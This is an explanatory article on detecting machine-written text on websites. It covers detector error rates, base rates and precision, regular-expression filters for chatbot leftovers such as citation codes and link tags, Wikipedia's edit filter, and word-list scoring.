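# Detecting machine-written text on websites: simple rules, learned classifiers and their reliability

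## How is a detector of machine-written text judged?

Detecting machine-written text means inferring, from the text alone, that a language model produced its wording. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text; chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A text counts as machine-written if a model produced most of its wording, whoever posted it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages and estimated that in August 2026 about 24% of the pages a web crawler can reach contained text that a model had generated or edited. Some sites ban machine-written text. In *Ask HN*, the user levkk asked the programmers' forum Hacker News for a way to flag AI-generated articles. A moderator replied that the forum already bans generated text in its own discussions, and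 that how to enforce the ban was a separate question.

Suppose a new member of a gardening forum posts four tidy paragraphs about tomato blight, and a moderator suspects a chatbot wrote them. The moderator could search the post for a fixed pattern, usually written as a regular expression, which is a formal description of a string of characters. A good target is a leftover marker, a string such as a citation code or a refusal that a chatbot or its interface accidentally leaves in copied text. The search gives a yes-or-no result, and the moderator can read any matching text. The moderator could also run a trained classifier, a model fitted to labelled human and machine examples. It returns a score for the post, say 0.98, and there is often no particular phrase to point to. The same measures apply to both detectors, although the results look very different.

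### Why machine text can differ from human text

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, given the text so far, and drawing one according to those probabilities. Text made this way tends to be more regular than what people write. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) measured this regularity with gzip, a file-compression program that replaces repeated strings with references to earlier ones. They compared human and model continuations of the same human-written openings, and the model texts shrank more. The gap widened after about 20 sentences. It was narrower between posts on Reddit and posts on Moltbook, a social network of AI agents, which makes this measure less helpful for checking forum posts. Model text also uses a smaller vocabulary. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*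 (2026) counted 46,260 different words in eight million words of model text and 122,758 in the same amount of human text.

Part of the difference comes from post-training, the later training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot with a set style of answering. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), raw and post-trained models continued the same human-written openings, and detectors flagged the post-trained models' text more often. Detectors therefore respond to a style of writing that some people also use. The differences are also between large collections of text, and a single 150-word post may fit in either collection.

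### Authorship, assistance and quality

Someone who asks whether a post "is AI" may want to know whether a model wrote the words, whether the poster had help from one, or whether the post is any good. Detectors address the wording, which doesn't show whether advice on tomato blight, for example, is correct. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, defends detectors but treats quality as a separate matter, arguing that a machine-written masterpiece is still a masterpiece and that the fraud lies in presenting it as one's own. Detectors also do badly when the task depends on content. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, tested ten detectors on finding only the machine-written sentences that answered the writing task directly or supplied a key idea. Most did much worse than on whole documents.

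AI assistance is harder to separate from AI authorship, because people use models for anything from fixing a comma to writing a complete draft. Hacker News prohibits the whole range with a guideline against "generated comments or AI-edited comments", which Agarwal quotes in *3,800 Developers Voted to Ban AI Comments on Hacker News*. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, instead asked authors to disclose AI use. Some then disclosed help that had not affected their wording, while others posted low-effort generated text with a note claiming they had edited it substantially.

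A text with mixed authorship has no clear label, even when everyone is honest about how it was written. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, separate a text's ideas (its claims, events and organisation) from its prose. A person or a model can supply either, which makes four kinds of document. Ronacher (2026), in *Interpreting Pangram*, deliberately produced a mixed text. He had a model write a short political post from an outline that a model had partly suggested, then rewrote every sentence by hand. Judged by its wording, the post is human-written, but a reader who objects to machine-made arguments would probably still object to it.

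In the reverse case, a person writes a draft and a model polishes it. Desai and colleagues count any human text edited by a model as machine-written, though in one set of their test collection the edits changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial classifier, labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. Because the same document can get opposite labels under the two standards, Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on this case. Even light editing can be enough for Pangram to flag a text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that it flagged most human-written research abstracts after a model had lightly edited them.

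Dycke and colleagues logged the edits of 99 people writing with and without a model. On average, a model had supplied 51% of the text, and the wording switched between human and machine about 23 times in some 460 words. Labeling such a text as human or AI requires choosing how much machine wording makes it AI. A text with 40% machine wording is AI if the threshold is 30%, but human if it is 50%. Many test sets don't state their threshold. Defining AI text as text that owes "most of its wording" to a model sets the threshold at half, which is only a convention.

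*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) goes further and calls such detectors' underlying idea of how text is produced obsolete. The argument concerns intellectual work, where people and models revise each other's text, and it applies poorly to spam. Dycke and colleagues consider a single label for the whole document suitable for bot networks and generated propaganda, where nobody has reworked the output. Such a label becomes less suitable as a person does more of the writing.

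### The error measures and the threshold

Once a site has decided what counts as machine-written, it can count a detector's errors. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags. The false negative rate is the share of machine-written texts that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, and the base rate is the share of all texts examined that are machine-written. The moderator with the tomato post needs to know the precision, because the detector has already flagged the post and the moderator must decide whether to believe it.

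A classifier returns a score, so somebody must also choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, write *s* for the score and τ for the threshold, and flag a text when *s* ≥ τ. The two error rates are then

false positive rate = Pr(*s* ≥ τ | human)

false negative rate = Pr(*s* < τ | machine)

Raising the threshold τ can only remove flags, usually including some correct ones along with the wrong ones. Emily Bender (2026) points out in *Pangram is not an oracle* that a detector that always returns "synthetic" misses no machine text, while one that always returns "authentic" wrongly flags no human text. A vendor who publishes only the false positive rate or only the false negative rate has therefore shown very little. Jabarian and Imas suggest first setting a cap on false positives, for example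 0.5%, and then adjusting the threshold until the detector stays under that cap on the relevant kind of text.

GPTZero, another commercial classifier, labels texts "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and attaches a level of confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that, on essays from before the release of ChatGPT, counting "Mixed" as AI use and accepting lower confidence raised the false positive rate about tenfold.

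No threshold removes both errors if the same text could have come from either source. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the limit. Let *P*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) and *P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) be the probabilities that a human source and a machine source produce the text *x*. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the lowest average error that any detector can reach is

½ Σ min{*P*<sub>H</sub>(*x*), *P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*)}

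where the sum runs over all possible texts. That is half the overlap between the two sources. A better classifier can approach this figure and cannot go below it. A longer text may help, since it can contain more evidence.

A detector's score is easy to misread. Schnell warns that "98% AI-generated" may be a rescaled score or an estimated share of AI-like sentences rather than the probability that a machine wrote the text. In Jabarian and Imas's tests of an open-source classifier called RoBERTa, the threshold that best separated human from machine texts was above 0.96 in all six genres, so a text that scored 0.95 was classified as human.

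AUROC measures how well a detector separates machine text from human text without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers use it mostly for comparisons. *SurfacePrint* (2026), for example, reports how well formatting habits alone separate model text from human text. Across five families of models, the mean AUROC was 0.771 for raw models and 0.917 after instruction tuning, a form of post-training.

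### What the base rate does to precision

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of machine-written posts and has a false positive rate of 1%. If 500 of a forum's 10,000 posts (5%) are machine-written, it correctly flags 475 of them and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 human posts, so its precision is 475 out of 570, or 83%. If only 50 of the 10,000 posts (0.5%) are machine-written, the same classifier flags on average 47.5 of them and 99.5 of the 9,950 human posts. Its precision falls to about 32%, so about two-thirds of the flagged posts were written by people.

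Suppose a rule that searches for leftover markers catches only 3% of machine posts and wrongly flags one human post in 100,000. The table compares this rule with the classifier at its original threshold and at a higher one, where the classifier catches 80% of machine posts with a false positive rate of 0.1%. All the rates are invented for illustration, and the counts are averages per 10,000 posts.

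| Detector | Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Machine posts missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 5% | 475 | 95 | 25 | 83% |
| Classifier | 0.5% | 47.5 | 99.5 | 2.5 | 32% |
| Classifier, higher threshold | 5% | 400 | 9.5 | 100 | 98% |
| Classifier, higher threshold | 0.5% | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| Leftover-marker rule | 5% | 15 | 0.1 | 485 | 99% |
| Leftover-marker rule | 0.5% | 1.5 | 0.1 | 48.5 | 94% |

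A flag multiplies the odds that a post is machine-written by the share of machine-written posts the detector catches, divided by its false positive rate. This factor is 95 for the classifier at its first threshold and 3,000 for the rule. At a base rate of 5%, the odds before any check are 1 to 19, so a flag from the classifier raises them to 5 to 1, which is the 83% probability in the table.

AUROC would make the rule look worse than it is. With ties counted as half, the rule scores about 0.515, barely better than guessing, because it gives 97% of machine posts the same score as human ones. Overall accuracy, the share of all posts that a detector labels correctly, can make a detector look better than it is. From the first forum to the second, the classifier's accuracy at its original threshold rises from 98.8% to 99.0%, even though its precision falls sharply. A detector that never flagged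 anything would label about 99.5% of the posts in the second forum correctly.

In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, VeryFinePrint (2026), who runs a community for romance books, mistook Pangram's advertised false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 for the chance that a flagged text is human. For a detector with that rate that catches 95% of machine-written texts, the two numbers are about equal if half of all texts are machine-written. If only 0.5% are, about one flag in 49 is wrong. The detector would still be excellent, but its flags would be wrong about 200 times as often as the moderator supposed.

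Real base rates vary widely. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 2.5% for Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024 and over 5% for new English Wikipedia articles. Visokay and colleagues estimate that machine-generated or machine-edited text appears on 11.6% of pages on the web's most heavily linked sites and 27.5% of pages on the least linked. The classifier in the example would have a precision of 71% at the Reddit rate and 97% at the 27.5% rate.

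A site seldom knows its own base rate, and counting flags overstates it when machine text is rare. In the second forum, the classifier flags 147 posts in 10,000, or about 1.5%, three times the true share. A site can correct for this by subtracting the false positive rate from the flagged share, then dividing by the difference between the share of machine posts caught and the false positive rate. Here, (0.0147 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) gives 0.005, the true share. This works only if the site knows the detector's error rates on its own kind of text. Visokay and colleagues estimated false positives partly from pages crawled before 2022, when hardly any contained machine text, and a forum with an archive can do the same with its old posts.

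## Which leftovers of chatbot use can a text filter catch?

The leftover-marker rule in the forum example missed 97% of the machine-written posts but was almost never wrong when it flagged a post. A real rule's flags can be nearly as accurate if it searches for a code that only a chatbot's interface produces, but they will be wrong far more often if it searches for a phrase that people like to quote.

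### Running a pattern on every submission

Most characters in a regular expression match themselves, and a few have special meanings. In the pattern `turn[0-9]+search[0-9]+`, `[0-9]` matches any digit, and the plus sign means "one or more of these". The pattern matches `turn0search1`, a string that ChatGPT sometimes leaves in copied text. Suppose a program that ignores case runs it on the post "Turn over the soil and search for grubs". The first four letters match, but the pattern then needs a digit and the post has a space. The program tries again from the second letter, then the third, and so on, and reaches the end of the post without a match.

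Wikipedia runs patterns like this on edits before saving them, with a tool called the edit filter. Wikipedia's edit filter documentation, *Edit filter/Documentation*, describes a small programming language made only for writing filter rules. A rule is a set of conditions on data about the edit, such as the lines it adds. A rule for ChatGPT's search codes could look like this:

```
page_namespace == 0
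& added_lines irlike "turn[0-9]+search[0-9]+"
& !(removed_lines irlike "turn[0-9]+search[0-9]+")
```

The first line limits the rule to encyclopedia articles. The second applies the pattern to the added text, and `irlike` means "matches this regular expression, ignoring capitals". The third line is needed because the software treats a changed line as one line removed and another added. Without it, correcting a comma in a line that already contained the code would trigger the rule.

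If an edit meets all of a rule's conditions, the software logs it. Depending on the rule's settings, the software can also tag the edit for review, warn the editor, refuse to save the edit or remove the editor's "autoconfirmed" status, which gives established accounts some extra rights. It can also block accounts, but the documentation lists that action as unavailable on Wikipedia. A rule can also just log matches, so volunteers can count the mistakes in the first few hundred before anyone receives a warning. As a further safeguard, Wikipedia caps the percentage of edits that a single rule may trigger on.

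A badly built regular expression can take exponentially longer to run as the edit gets longer, because the program tries more and more ways of dividing up the text. Short patterns for fixed codes rarely have this problem. Each expression also adds a fixed overhead, so the documentation recommends merging several into one. The filter language includes a function that converts look-alike characters to a standard form, which helps catch phrases disguised with accented letters. The function also turns the digit 3 into an E, so it would break a pattern that needs digits.

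### Leftovers from strongest to weakest

Interface codes are the strongest evidence, because people have almost no reason to type them. A citation appears as a small link in a chatbot's window, but copying the answer can also copy the code behind the link. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, which volunteers illustrate with real edits, lists `contentReference[oaicite:0]` and `turn0search0`, which editors first noticed in February 2025. The number after "search" rises as the text goes on, and the code sometimes contains "news", "image" or "file" instead of "search". xAI's chatbot Grok leaves different codes, and editors found one of them, `grok_render_citation_card_json`, in a draft from May 2026. Someone therefore has to keep adding new codes to the filter. Some codes also resemble ordinary text. ChatGPT sometimes replaces a citation with the name of a site and "+1", as in "Wikipedia+1",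 but "+1" is a poor pattern for a forum's filter because members also write it to agree with one another.

A text filter can also catch the tags that chatbots add to links. ChatGPT may add `utm_source=chatgpt.com` to the address of a page it cites. Websites use this kind of tag to record where visitors came from. Microsoft's Copilot may add `utm_source=copilot.com`, and Grok uses `referrer=grok.com`, while Gemini and Claude add such tags less often. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing treats ChatGPT's tag as near-definitive proof that ChatGPT was involved. The rare exceptions include addresses that Google indexed with the tag already in them.

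The tag shows that ChatGPT supplied the link, but ChatGPT may not have written the prose, because some editors ask a chatbot only to find a source for a sentence already in the article. On Wikipedia, the edit history shows whether the link arrived with the sentence or later. A forum post usually arrives all at once, so a moderator has no such history to check. The tag also stays on the link when one member copies it from another's post.

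An unfilled placeholder is a blank a chatbot left for its user to fill in, such as "[Your Name]" or `INSERT_SOURCE_URL_30`. Wikipedia's editors search for unfinished dates such as 2025-XX-XX with the pattern `20[0-9][0-9]-(XX|xx)-(XX|xx)`, where the vertical bar means "or". A match shows that someone left a template unfinished, but a person may have written the template. Wikipedia offers some templates for new articles, and a few of its standard fact boxes contain comments asking editors to add a detail if they have a reliable source. An editor therefore has to check whether Wikipedia supplied the blank before blaming a chatbot.

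Some people paste a chatbot's whole reply, including the remarks addressed to them. A Wikipedia draft from April 2026 contained the instruction "Delete this section before submission", followed by advice on what to tell a reviewer who questioned the sources. A reader would have little doubt that a chatbot wrote this, but a filter has to look for fixed phrases. The best known is "as an AI language model", which comes from the refusals that chatbots used to give. A filter for this phrase will also match text by people who are quoting it or joking with it. According to the advice page, outright refusals have become increasingly rare, so the filter now catches less machine-written text.

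Markdown, which marks formatting with ordinary characters such as two asterisks on each side of a bold word, is the weakest of these leftovers. Chatbots write in Markdown and their windows display it as formatted text, but some copy buttons preserve the asterisks. Wikipedia uses a different markup, so the asterisks stay visible on the page. As of October 2026, the advice page ranks Markdown among the most common signs of newly generated text on Wikipedia. By itself it proves little, since programmers and regular users of Reddit or Discord type it out of habit, and a newcomer may assume that Wikipedia accepts it. Faulty Wikipedia markup mixed with Markdown is much stronger evidence, especially inside the three backticks that enclose computer code in Markdown. On a forum that supports Markdown, a filter for it would mostly flag members' ordinary formatting.

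Ordinary software can leave strange traces too. Between 2018 and 2023, a design fault in one of Wikipedia's editing tools caused many people to accidentally insert irrelevant medical references. In 2020, for example, someone added a reference to a paper about rat livers to a list of Disney television films this way. An editor who found that reference today might well suspect a chatbot, because chatbots can also cite irrelevant papers.

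### Three patterns and five posts

The gardening forum could start with three patterns, all of which ignore capitals:

```
A   turn[0-9]+(search|news|image|file)[0-9]+|contentReference\[oaicite:[0-9]+\]
B   utm_source=(chatgpt\.com|openai|copilot\.com)
C   as an ai language model
```

A backslash makes the next character match literally. Without it, a square bracket would open a set of characters and a full stop would match any character. The table shows the results of running the patterns on five invented posts.

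| Post | Match | What the member did |
|---|---|---|
| Start the copper spray early. citeturn0search1 | A | Pasted an answer from ChatGPT |
| This page on blight helped me: …/blight?utm_source=chatgpt.com | B | Wrote the sentence, and got the link from ChatGPT |
| As an AI language model, I cannot examine your tomatoes, but here are some tips. | C | Pasted a chatbot's reply |
| My brother won't weed. "As an AI language model, I have no hands," he says. | C | Told a joke |
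| Late blight spreads quickly in wet weather. Remove affected leaves promptly. | None | Pasted an answer from a chatbot |

Pattern C flags the pasted reply and the joke alike. A condition on position can separate them:

```
^as an ai language model, i (cannot|can't)
```

The caret restricts the match to the start of the post, where a pasted refusal often begins. The pattern still catches the pasted reply but no longer flags the joke. However, a condition that removes false matches can also remove true ones. The new pattern misses a refusal that opens with "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model", and it misses "can’t" with a curly apostrophe. It also flags a member's post that opens with "As an AI language model, I cannot stop eating tomatoes".

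Forum software usually records which part of a post is quoted from an earlier one, so a filter can skip that part. It can also skip threads about chatbots, where members are likely to discuss the codes themselves. Even pattern A needs an exception of this kind, because it would match a post asking what `contentReference[oaicite:1]` means, as well as Wikipedia's advice page. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, Wikipedia's guide for volunteers who look for machine-written articles, recommends searching for several suspicious phrases at once to reduce obvious false positives.

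The guide also tells editors to check when the text was added. Text added before 2023 is almost certainly not machine-written, but the guide warns that searches for the listed signs turn it up "startlingly often". A site that scans its archive can therefore leave out everything older than ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. The cutoff can be later for a particular code. Nobody had yet reported `turn0search0` in 2023, for example, so a moderator who finds it in a post from that year should check whether the member edited the post afterwards.

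A correct match doesn't show how much of the post came from a chatbot. The code in the first post shows that its author copied something from ChatGPT. But if the same code came at the end of one sentence in a 600-word post, a person might have written the other 580 words. That post would then be human-written if a post counts as machine-written only when a model produced most of its wording, even though it contains the strongest kind of marker. A moderator can use the code as a reason to ask the member about the rest.

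### What phrase searches have found

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) describe how a search for the phrase "as an ai language model" led to a network of more than a thousand fake accounts on Twitter. The search covered tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people posting or retweeting ChatGPT's output. The other 24 were probably bots, meaning accounts that software controls at least in part.

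The phrase was a poor sign of a bot, with a precision of about 24% in that sample. It was a better sign of machine-written text, because many of the people who posted it were openly sharing something ChatGPT had written. The search would therefore be more precise for a site that wants to remove machine-written text than for one that wants to remove bots, but neither would want to punish someone for posting a screenshot or a joke.

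While checking accounts, Yang and Menczer noticed that some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. They selected all 1,140 accounts in their collection that had posted the phrase and linked to at least one of these sites, and named the network "fox8" after one of the sites. The accounts' behavior supported this choice. They posted selfies taken from other people's pages and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Two fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to be connected by a reply as two of the other accounts that had posted the phrase.

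Analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, looked for websites that publish chatbot text with little or no human oversight. According to *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, they searched for typical chatbot phrases on several search engines and a media monitoring service, then used text classification to verify the results. In May 2023, The Verge reported a count of 49 sites in *AI is being used to generate whole spam sites*.

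Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues report in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* that the count had reached 3,006 by 17 March 2026. NewsGuard had changed its method by then and now uses Pangram's classifier to find sites with a substantial share of apparently machine-written content, after which its analysts remove false positives. The Decoder reported that the number had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. The rise from 49 to 3,006 can't be used as a growth rate for such sites, because part of it may come from the classifier finding sites that never published a telltale phrase.

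Wikipedia's volunteers have used phrase searches in the same way. Slashdot's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* gives the example of the article on the Chester Mental Health Center, which in November 2023 contained the words "As of my last knowledge update in January 2022", a phrase chatbots use to indicate how recent their information is. Searches for ChatGPT's common phrases have also found machine-written text in scientific journals and in Google Books. Artur Strzelecki used the phrase about the last knowledge update in the title of a December 2024 article on ChatGPT text in papers from leading journals. No author or editor had deleted the phrase from those papers before publication.

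Most of these examples date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots more often refused requests and mentioned their last update. More recent examples on Wikipedia tend to contain interface codes, which are left by faults in the software around the model. A company can fix such a fault without changing how its model writes, and a filter's pattern for that code will then stop matching new posts.

### Why the counts are a minimum

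Yang and Menczer found the fox8 accounts by searching for the phrase, so their collection leaves out any bot from the same network that never posted it. The phrase was probably rare even in the tweets of the bots that did post it. The search found about 1.3 tweets with the phrase per account, and an average fox8 account had about 150 tweets in all. If the fox8 accounts posted the phrase about as often as the other accounts in the search, a filter that judged each tweet separately would have caught only about 1% of the network's tweets.

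The collection also contains likely bots outside fox8. If the 100 accounts checked by hand were typical, about 2,200 of the 9,112 accounts were bots, nearly twice as many as in fox8. This estimate covers only accounts that posted the phrase, so it leaves out bots whose operators filtered out refusals before posting. Operators could do this with the same regular expression that a website uses to find refusals.

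The number of matches on a site is the number of machine-written posts multiplied by the share that contain a marker. If a forum finds 30 posts with markers and 3% of its machine-written posts contain one, it has about 1,000 machine-written posts. If the share is 0.2%, it has about 15,000. The search doesn't measure the share, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

One recent experiment suggests that the share of machine-written posts containing such leftovers can be very low. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two models write social media messages in the style of real users. They discarded about 0.2% of the samples because these contained leftovers from the instructions. The experiment shows that a program can produce thousands of messages with hardly any leftovers for a filter to find. The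 figure doesn't carry over to an ordinary forum, because the messages came straight from the models, without a chat window or a person copying the text. To measure the share on its own site, a forum would have to collect machine-written posts by a method that doesn't depend on leftovers, then count how many contain them.

Without that measurement, changes over time are hard to interpret. If pattern A matched 40 posts in March and 10 in April, members might have pasted less from ChatGPT, or OpenAI might have fixed the copying fault.

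## Can a list of typical chatbot words identify a post?

Most machine-written posts contain no leftover marker, so a filter can only check their ordinary wording. A word-list filter counts words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" or "tapestry", and flags a post that contains too many of them. People use these words too. The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) compares attributing a text to a model because of one "delve" with attributing it to Jane Austen because it contains "imprudence". A match only changes the probability that a model wrote the post. A site can calculate the change if it knows how often people and models each use the word.

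### From a list to a score

The builder of a word-list filter compares human and machine texts of the same kind and picks out words that are much more frequent in the machine texts. Each word gets a weight that increases with the difference in frequency. The filter adds up the weights of the listed words in a post and divides the total by the post's length, since a long post has more chances to contain any given word. If the result is above a threshold, the filter flags the post.

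The weights can come from counts. Suppose "tapestry" appears in 10% of the machine-written posts on the gardening forum and 0.4% of the human ones, so it is 25 times as common in machine-written posts. If 5% of all posts are machine-written, finding the word in a post raises the odds that a machine wrote it from 1:19 to 25:19, a probability of about 57%.

Now suppose members switch to a new model that uses "tapestry" in only 0.8% of its posts. The ratio falls to 2, and the word now gives odds of 2 to 19, or a probability of about 10%. The filter would still flag posts containing the word, but about nine in ten of those flags would be wrong.

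If a post contains several listed words, the filter can multiply their ratios:

odds after = odds before × *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub> × … × *r*<sub>n</sub>

Each *r* is how many times more likely that word is to appear in a machine-written post than in a human-written one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each word adds points to a total. With base-2 logarithms, each point doubles the odds, so a ratio of 2 adds one point and a ratio of 25 adds 4.6. The starting odds of 1 to 19 count as −4.2 points. A word list with these weights is a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that programmers have long used in spam filters. It is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another. A moderator who guesses the weights is using the same method.

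A full naive Bayes classifier also takes missing words into account, but one missing word makes little difference. In the first example, 90% of machine-written posts and 99.6% of human ones don't contain "tapestry", so its absence lowers the probability that a post is machine-written only from 5% to about 4.5%.

By the same reasoning, a given number of matches is weaker evidence in a longer post. Suppose people use the listed words once per 1,000 words and models use them five times. If the words are scattered at random, finding *k* of them in a post of *L* words multiplies the odds that a model wrote it by 5<sup>*k*</sup> × e<sup>−0.004*L*</sup>. Three matches in a 150-word post multiply the odds by 69, which raises a probability of 5% to 78%. Three matches in a 1,500-word post lower the same 5% to 1.6%, because a model would on average have used 7.5 listed words at that length. At these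 rates, about 47% of machine-written 150-word posts would contain no listed words.

Many lists also contain very common words. Pew Research Center counted "AI vocabulary" on nearly half a million web pages for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). The list of 27 entries, which appears in *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked*, includes "key", "essential" and "significant". Pages from the first half of 2026 used the listed words about 26 times per 10,000 words, or 1.3 times per 500-word page. A filter that flagged every page with a match would therefore flag a large share of the web.

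### Why two words are not independent evidence

Suppose "vibrant" has the same ratio as "tapestry". Naive Bayes multiplies 25 by 25 and raises the probability from 5% to 97%. But the two words suit the same style, and a member who describes a flower bed as a tapestry may well call it vibrant too. If half the machine-written posts with "tapestry" also contain "vibrant", and a fifth of the human posts with "tapestry" do, then "vibrant" multiplies the odds by only 2.5. The probability is then 77%, so people wrote almost a quarter of the posts with both words.

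The overcounting happens because human writers who use one of these words tend to use the others too. If only models combined them, a post with both would be stronger evidence than naive Bayes assumes. According to Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, one or two typical words may be a coincidence, but a large number in one edit is among the strongest signs of AI use. This works for most editors, but less well for someone who naturally writes like a travel brochure or a grant application. That person may get one of the highest scores on the site.

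A forum can avoid assuming independence by measuring the whole list's false positive rate on its posts from before ChatGPT.

### How researchers found the words

One way to find words that models overuse is to compare how a model and a person continue the same text. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) started with 12,000 human texts, including academic articles, news, fiction and television scripts. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the results with what the human author wrote next. Some models refused or gave very short answers, which left 8,290 texts with a usable continuation from all six.

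GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used from May 2024, wrote "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its continuations. Meta's Llama 3 models used words at rates much closer to the human ones before post-training than after it, which suggests that post-training causes much of the overuse. Some words can also suggest that a person wrote the text, since the post-trained models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did.

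A list built this way still needs checking by hand, because it can include words that wouldn't help a forum identify machine-written posts. The smaller raw Llama model wrote "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times. The post-trained Llama models appeared to overuse "continuation" because they sometimes began with "Here is the continuation of the text".

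Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, found typical chatbot words without generating any machine text. They adapted a method from studies of excess deaths, which compare the deaths in a pandemic with the number expected without one. They analysed 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. For each word they calculated *p*, the share of 2024 abstracts containing it, and *q*, the share expected from extending the trend between 2021 and 2022. The difference *p* − *q* is most useful for common words and the ratio *p*/*q* for rare ones. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, while the share containing "delves" was 28 times the expected share.

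They found 454 words with a clear excess in 2024. The previous record was 190 words in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and almost all of those concerned the subject of the research, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the words concerned style, and two-thirds of these were verbs. The use of "showcasing", for example, rose tenfold, which a new disease would hardly explain.

Kobak and colleagues then combined words to estimate how many authors had used a model. The share of abstracts with at least one of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "within", was 13.4 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate set of 291 rarer words, the difference was 13.6 points. They concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. The true share could be higher, because a processed abstract may contain none of the words. The 13.5% figure also includes abstracts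 that a person wrote and a model polished, so it isn't the share that were machine-written.

The estimates ranged from about 5% for authors in the United Kingdom to about 20% for authors in China. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers might use models just as often but be better at noticing and deleting unnatural words, which could explain part of the gap.

### Why one abstract is harder than a million

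Suppose 40% of a million abstracts would have contained "potential" without chatbots, but 45.2% did. Chance would typically shift a share this size by only about 0.05 percentage points, so the 5.2-point increase is easy to detect. But 400,000 of the 452,000 abstracts with the word would have contained it anyway, so a randomly chosen abstract with the word has about a 12% chance of belonging to the excess.

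A rarer word can be much better evidence. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, so about 27 of every 28 abstracts containing it were part of the excess. If chatbots caused the whole excess, "delves" was a strong sign in 2024 that a model had helped with an abstract. However, each of the 291 rarer words appeared in fewer than 2% of abstracts, so a filter for any one of them would miss most of the 13.5% that models had processed. Kobak and colleagues accept that their method cannot identify individual abstracts.

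*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tried to separate papers from before and after ChatGPT by their linguistic features, and reached an AUROC of only 0.65. The low figure doesn't show that the features were poor, because many of the later papers were probably written without a model. If models had processed 30% of the later papers, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 0.65, because it would rank the processed papers above all the earlier ones but couldn't tell the rest from the earlier ones.

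### Word lists with dates

Wikipedia's editors keep separate lists for different periods, because the typical words change when the models do. The table shows some words from each list on the advice page.

| Period | Model | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | GPT-4 | delve, tapestry, testament, intricate, boasts, meticulously |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o | align with, fostering, showcasing, pivotal, vibrant |
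| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | GPT-5 | emphasizing, enhance, highlighting, showcasing |
| From mid-2026 | GPT-6 | clearer, dependable, echoed, practical, quietly, steady |

"Delve" became less common in machine-written text later in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. The newest list shares almost no words with the first. It also seems less suitable for a gardening forum, where members often use words such as "steady" and "practical" in ordinary advice. The editors describe their dates as a rough guide, and one list can't cover every chatbot. Grok, for example, still overused "underscore" in 2026, as well as scientific-sounding words such as "empirical" and "causal".

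Some newer signs are remarks rather than single words. Around the middle of 2026, editors often found disclaimers about which sources were available and how readers should use them. By October, these disclaimers were among the most common signs of newly generated text on Wikipedia. They often came with a comment on why some distinction was important. Because a chatbot can word such a disclaimer in many ways, a reader can recognize it more easily than a list of fixed phrases can catch it.

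*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study for the marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 articles that nine models had written on the same topics. It found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra overused around 3,700 words, phrases and sentence patterns, slightly more than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the patterns found in either model appeared in both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Across all nine models, 65% of the patterns were specific to one company's models, so a list made from ChatGPT's writing would miss much of what is typical of Claude or Gemini.

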